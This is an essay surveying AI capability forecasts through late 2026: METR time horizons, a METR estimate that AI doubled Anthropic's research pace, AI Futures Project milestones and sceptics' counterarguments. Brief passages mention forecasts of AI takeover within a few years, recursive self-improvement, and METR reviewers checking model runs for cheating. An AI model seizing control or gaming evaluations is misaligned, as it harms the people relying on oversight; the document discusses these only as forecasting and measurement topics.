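The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel called LEAP every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first answers, from 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. One participant, the writer Benjamin Todd, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026.

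| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | most panellists | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
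| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | Todd | $225 billion at the end of 2026 | open, but may prove too high |

Most of the panel was less optimistic than Todd about the first two, and so missed by more. He ranks AI experts' forecasts as somewhat too slow, and those of superforecasters and the general public as the slowest. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political and economic questions. Assuming that things will go on roughly as before is usually a good start there, but it works badly when a quantity doubles every few months.

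The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task models would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model's time horizon was one and a half hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year and thought in October that this was on track.

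He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged how scores rise from a low base. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark that seems stuck near zero can soon be half solved.

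Todd's verdict calls for some caution because he has an interest in showing that progress beat expectations, and he picked many of the measures. The forecasts he used also came from a panel that mostly underestimated progress, while the AI Digest's respondents, answering months earlier, got FrontierMath almost exactly right for the end of 2025. Whether forecasters expected progress to be too slow depends a good deal on which group is considered.

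The panellists have since raised their forecasts slightly, on average. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology as important as credit cards and 8 is one as important as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

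### Mathematics

The largest errors were about unsolved problems in mathematics. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2023 their answer was 2050. Todd reports that the median in December 2024 was about 2054. If the two figures are comparable, researchers moved their forecast back about four years while AI was rapidly getting closer to solving such a problem.

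The median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, Alpöge and Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

AI may have reached the milestone even before the first solution appeared, because the surveys counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced companies could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. One could object, however, that AI did not solve the Riemann hypothesis alone, since Alpöge guided the search.

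A median of 2054 implies about a 5% chance of success by the end of 2026, if respondents thought success equally likely in every year until it came. The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if they started from the end of 2025 and expected the yearly chance to stay the same. Todd himself gave 7% by the end of 2027. Bad luck is a poor explanation for these forecasts, given two such problems within three months and hundreds of lesser ones, though any of the forecasters could claim it.

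Todd says he went wrong by expecting a wide gap between hard problems whose answers somebody already knows, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Many sceptics and enthusiasts shared this belief, and it was reasonable. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

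### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known people have also made forecasts that proved too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists prominent claims and marks as missed four of the first five to fall due.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 |
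| Elon Musk, head of xAI, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human by next year | end of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" this year and materially change what companies produce | end of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 |

Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists, which was bad advice. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and the country still has a shortage. The AI Forecast Ledger uses these numbers to grade Hinton's claim about performance, but employment is an imperfect test of it. A hospital may need more radiologists even if software reads certain scans better than they do, because radiologists also do other work and cheaper scans can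 lead doctors to order more.

Musk's claim failed on any ordinary reading. Altman's and Amodei's are harder to judge. Altman only said that agents "may" join the workforce, and some programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents by the end of 2025, so whether he was right depends on how large a change counts as material. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Most listeners probably took him to mean all the code in the world, but a claim about his own company's code would have been much easier to fulfil.

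The one correct forecast on the list was the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 that year, exactly the mark needed for gold.

The AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the loudest forecasts, so its success rate of one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. A delay from six months to 18 is still a threefold error. That matters little to someone who wants to know the general direction of AI, but it would ruin a business plan. With the same threefold error, human-level AI forecast to arrive in five years would arrive in 15.

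#### Jobs and growth

AI has not yet had a large effect on economic growth or total employment. Todd and most other forecasters expected this, but it counts against people who thought the economy would change as fast as benchmark scores, including the AI Digest respondents who predicted that job losses would make AI the public's top worry in 2025.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI largely agrees but thinks revenue may be an exception. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was nearly twice what even an unusually bullish group had forecast. But revenue reflects what buyers expect to gain as well as what they have gained, and $30 billion in revenue is tiny beside a world economy of more than $100 trillion. These figures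 could fit a technology that will soon be very useful, or one that customers are still trying out.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Many readers thought the pace absurd. By Todd's account, events have since moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. After 18 months at that rate, the world would be two to five months behind the story.

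Revenue was higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

*AI 2027* described the course of events its creators thought most likely, but their median forecasts were for later dates because they thought long delays were more plausible than great accelerations. Somewhat slower progress than the scenario describes is therefore about what they expected.

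In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues argued that reality was ahead of the scenario on one important measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress at the company by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. This is the main reason they moved their forecasts earlier.

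This comparison is less certain than the one for revenue. METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and at the bottom of that range the five-month lead would shrink or vanish. The scenario also places its most extraordinary events in 2027 and later. Its predictions of better models and fast-growing companies, which continued existing trends, have been right so far, but its claim that AI research will accelerate rapidly once AI does most of the research has not yet been tested.

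### Do these errors carry over to human-level AI?

If people underestimated AI on benchmarks, they may also have underestimated how soon human-level AI will come, but the AI Digest survey gives a reason to be careful with this argument. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. The year's results are therefore no reason to prefer either group's date for HLMI.

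This can happen because people may expect HLMI late for two different reasons. They may think that scores will rise slowly, or that scores will rise quickly but mean less than they appear to. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several decades. An important part of their disagreement is about how much a benchmark shows. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback. A real AI research project can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once, so a model can match human experts on RE-Bench without being able to run such a project.

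The argument is weaker still for HLMI, which arrives only when AI can do the last remaining task. A forecaster might expect AI to solve famous mathematical problems in 2040, manage a company in 2045 and wire a house in 2050. If she learns in 2026 that her mathematics forecast was 14 years too late, her date for HLMI stays at 2050 unless the news also changes her forecast for wiring. Surveys have been too early about some physical tasks, like folding laundry, so she has some reason to keep the wiring date.

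But she should change some of her dates. People usually expected mathematics to take decades because they thought it needed insight and that machines were far from having any. They would have given the same reason for expecting AI to be slow at scientific research or at finding new methods for AI. The results of 2026 count against that reason in those fields too. So a forecaster whose late date for human-level AI depends on machines being unable to produce new ideas should bring it forward, possibly by a lot. A forecaster whose date depends on robots that can work in people's homes, or on AI that can manage a messy project for months with nobody checking the answers, has much less reason to change it.

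## What supports forecasts of less than five years?

Researchers who expect human-level AI before the end of 2031 mostly argue that the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially, that AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI, and that each improvement could speed up the next. All three claims are about what machines can do, so the argument could succeed even if nobody ever builds a faithful model of the mind.

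### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group measures it:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
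2. An AI model attempts each task six times, using software tools. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In its simplest form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

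where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, or 5.4 hours. Then *k* is about 0.86, and the model should succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 135-hour tasks.

A 50% horizon is therefore far from reliability, but the chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

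The horizon also does not measure how long a model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in a single attempt and look up less information.

### How fast the horizon is growing

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, so even this crude two-point comparison shows rapid growth.

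Horizons used to grow more slowly, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, extended that trend, allowed for some acceleration, and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

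#### From 27 hours to a year

A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. If the trend continues, we can calculate when the horizon will reach that length:

- 2,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 74, which is about 6.2 doublings
- 6.2 × 3.6 months ≈ 22 months, or late 2028
- 6.2 × 7 months ≈ 43 months, or mid-2030

Both dates fall within five years. The next table repeats the calculation for two harder targets. The middle row is for 80% success, again assuming that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. The bottom row is for a hypothetical type of work in which today's horizon is 100 times shorter than on METR's tasks.

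| Horizon now | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, at 50% success | 6.2 | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 5.4 hours, at 80% success | 8.5 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 16 minutes, at 50% success | 12.9 | late 2030 | 2034 |

The bottom row matters because METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A field that starts far behind can catch up by 2031 only if its horizon doubles quickly.

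Measurement errors make little difference to these dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would move the late-2028 date by four months at the present pace.

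The assumption that the doubling continues is much more important. METR's measurements stop far short of 2,000 hours, and doublings need not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship was steadier for longer tasks, which gives some support to extending the trend from 27 hours. The recent pace also depended on rapid growth in computing power and on AI's help with research, and both would have to continue.

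An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon would not necessarily be human-level. METR's tasks are self-contained, and it compares models with newcomers to a project rather than with people who have worked on it for years. Lifland and colleagues used these horizons to forecast their Automated Coder milestone but came to see the method as weak, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter on real work inside AI companies.

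### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out whether AI was accelerating its own development. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

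The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
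| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making about two years' worth of progress in one. The figure for all developers is lower. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

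Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI had caused 80% of the current acceleration, but did not apply that figure to late 2025, when other factors probably mattered more. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, and adding this to 1 gives the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

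Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order not to help other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Only the scores of unreleased models rule this out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.)

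The measured acceleration is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have improved faster on well-specified tasks. The claim that AI caused most of that acceleration depends much more on trusting METR's judgement.

#### How much faster must the researchers be?

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Her reasoning works roughly as follows:

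1. Models improve because of more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, making two in total.
2. To make four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. Algorithmic progress must therefore triple.
3. Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work. Tripling it with the same experiments budget takes 3², or nine, times as much work.

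Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the necessary increase at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner. She compares a tenfold increase to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which agrees well with her estimate, although people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. If we start from METR's figure of 1.4 times for all developers, the same steps give only about three times as much work.

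The other public evidence is weaker. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In a document for its stock-market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

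### When the speed-up feeds on itself

If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, progress can accelerate without any increase in staff. Suppose that reaching some milestone would take four years at the old pace, and that research now goes twice as fast. If the pace stays there, the milestone is two years away. But suppose each old-style year of progress also makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. Then the four years' worth of progress takes

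1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4.5 + 1/6.75 ≈ 1.2 years,

or about 14 months, and the next four years' worth takes only three months.

Diminishing returns could cancel this out. If each year's worth of progress at the old pace also made the next improvements 1.5 times harder to find, progress would stay at twice that pace. The dispute is over which grows faster, AI's contribution to research or the difficulty of finding new ideas. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

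#### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project simulates this loop. Its model combines training compute and better algorithms into one quantity, "effective compute", and estimates how much of it each milestone requires. As effective compute grows, AI takes over coding and reaches the Automated Coder milestone. It also gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate. An AI that has better taste than the best human researchers and can do the rest of their work is a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company could then use many copies of it to develop "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

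TED-AI would be able to automate all white-collar work, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI that exclude physical work, but not HLMI.

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they estimated its date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
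| Extending the recent growth in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help with research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

Several of these methods depend on figures from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

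The earliest date is also the least secure. In August, the model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most favourable to fast progress. By keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, the forecasters assume that the model was sound and that something unlikely happened. The model may instead have been wrong. Lifland and colleagues consider various reasons why it failed to predict the speed-up but reach no firm conclusion. The model predicts slower progress if the simulated futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. The forecasters published in a hurry and say that there may be mistakes, though they doubt that any would change the main result.

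#### Later, then earlier

The group's dates have moved a good deal in both directions.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: AI takes over coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027; medians somewhat later |
| End of 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
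| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The entries cover different milestones, so they don't form a single series. Part of the apparent move to later dates comes from comparing the most likely year in Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* with medians. Progress was also slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would delay the move from automated coding to superintelligence until between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

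The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year, three months after the previous forecast. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for November's revision. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a forecast that depends so heavily on one estimate could move back just as quickly. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.24, and most of the reason for November's revision would disappear.

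### Other forecasters

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of Google DeepMind, also give early dates. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test, which very few people could pass, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

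Legg forecasts "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. His lower threshold may explain why his date is earlier than Hassabis's.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that a takeover was possible within six to 12 months. These forecasts imply that he sees a substantial chance, by the end of 2029, of AI that is more capable than people in the ways that matter for taking control, though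 they don't give a median date for human-level AI.

Patel, who had stressed how slowly models were becoming useful, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

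| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | provisionally 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | high risk by late 2029 |

These six pieces of evidence are not independent. Mowshowitz describes many people besides the AI Futures Project reconsidering their dates because of METR's report. These forecasters also volunteered their dates, and volunteered dates tend to be early. Hassabis and Legg can see models that the public can't, but they also work for a company that sells AI.

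Some of the dates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 on this assumption, but they want the whole industry to pause before building one. If companies took this advice, 2027 would pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

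## Why are forecasts of less than five years doubted?

Well-informed sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams defends "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics doubt that AI will soon improve itself, surpass people at everything and transform the world within a few years. They accept what AI can already do, and they do not assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Williams is broadly sympathetic to their view but knows of no decisive argument for it. The best arguments show at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale.

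Five objections are common, and some are much stronger than others. The strongest is that AI's measured gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers. The next strongest is that an AI that can do AI research may still lack expertise in other fields. Both are better arguments against human-level AI arriving by 2027 than by 2031. A third objection is that organisations change slowly, but this mostly delays AI's effects rather than its arrival. Critics also say that present methods lack something essential, but models have since acquired many of the abilities they named. Finally, forecasters have incentives to exaggerate, but so do sceptics, and neither fact is evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

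### Tasks without an answer key

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work.

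METR's own tests in November gave these doubts some support. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

#### Six days to write a paper

The most detailed evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike those it can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

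The agents reviewed the literature, did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the scientists' own and dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

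Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and saw nearly all the same faults, so the faults were not limited to one model. But they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on raising a known score.

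The rejections also fit METR's trend better than they seem to. If such a paper takes one person 500 hours, the curve used earlier gives a model with a 27-hour horizon only about a 7% chance of success, so we should expect two failures. The agents' poor judgement about when to give up on an idea is more informative, because that judgement may not improve at the same rate as coding.

#### Worse, or slower to improve?

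Todd's *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a test of realistic legal work, but by November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Redwood Research has experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and compares their scores with models' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

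Todd thinks AI is a couple of years behind on such work, and that four more years of present trends would probably make it superhuman at much of it. Some of his examples are easier to check than the work they represent, however. In Redwood's test, models judge arguments and do not have to produce any. These skills can come apart: the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents could not repair them. (The reviewers may simply have rejected everything, since neither paper was good.)

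Another estimate of the gap comes from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. Naam compared these with time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. How long the internal horizon takes to reach the level of the benchmark depends on how fast it grows:

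| Internal horizon doubles every | Time to grow 33-fold |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 18 months |
| 7 months | about 3 years |
| 12 months | about 5 years |

The first two rows agree with Todd's "couple of years". Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than in the extrapolations. That would favour a later row, although four months at one company is not much evidence. A two-year gap would make most forecasts for 2027 wrong but leave plenty of time before the end of 2031. A five-year gap would also rule out 2031 for any definition that includes messy professional work.

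### From AI research to everything else

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the best case against the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Tadepalli had written an explanation of METR's report on Anthropic that largely endorsed its findings, but he then grew less comfortable with them.

The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually everything, as one more problem for AI research. People who forecast later dates usually doubt this step. They argue that gaining expertise in other fields requires data from those fields, which AI research cannot supply. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report should not change their minds.

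An AI system can use the company's computers to test a new training method within hours or days. In drug development, for example, each trial to find out whether a promising drug will fail in patients takes years. Making AI research ten times faster would not shorten these trials, because patients would take just as long to respond.

One reply is that better learning methods would need less data. People become experts after seeing far fewer examples than a language model does, so such methods must be possible. Todd thinks finding them is probably itself a task with checkable results and could take as little as a year. Copies of an AI could also pool their experience. A thousand copies working for a year in a thousand law firms would collect a thousand years of practice, though the firms would first have to agree to use them.

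Tadepalli finds it plausible that hard-to-check work is a bottleneck but says he has not thought about it enough to argue the case. Neither side has much evidence, because no AI yet meets the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher. The disagreement matters most for forecasts whose definitions cover every occupation and does not affect forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

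Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

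If that happened at Anthropic, dividing METR's estimate of 1.9 by 1.24 would leave about 1.5 for AI and everything else. The lower estimate of 1.4, for all developers, would leave only about 1.1.

Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, than its best models. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates from this that AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times faster and speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%. He expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

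The OpenAI survey understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful. But that model dates from December 2025, so the survey covers much the same period as METR's comparison. A better reply is that METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data, including on computing power, and still attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli, like other outsiders, has seen only the redacted version of METR's report.

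If Tadepalli is right, the main reason for November's revision no longer holds, which removes much of the case for 2027. The case for 2031 is weakened less, because in August, before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo already gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

### Organisations that change slowly

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that when society feels the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an early version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, not to play down its importance.

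Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and concern for patients' safety. They criticise people who end their analysis there. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators might work faster.

This is a well-supported reason to expect late effects, but, as Sarma and colleagues argue, when AI becomes able to do a job is a separate question from when people start using it.

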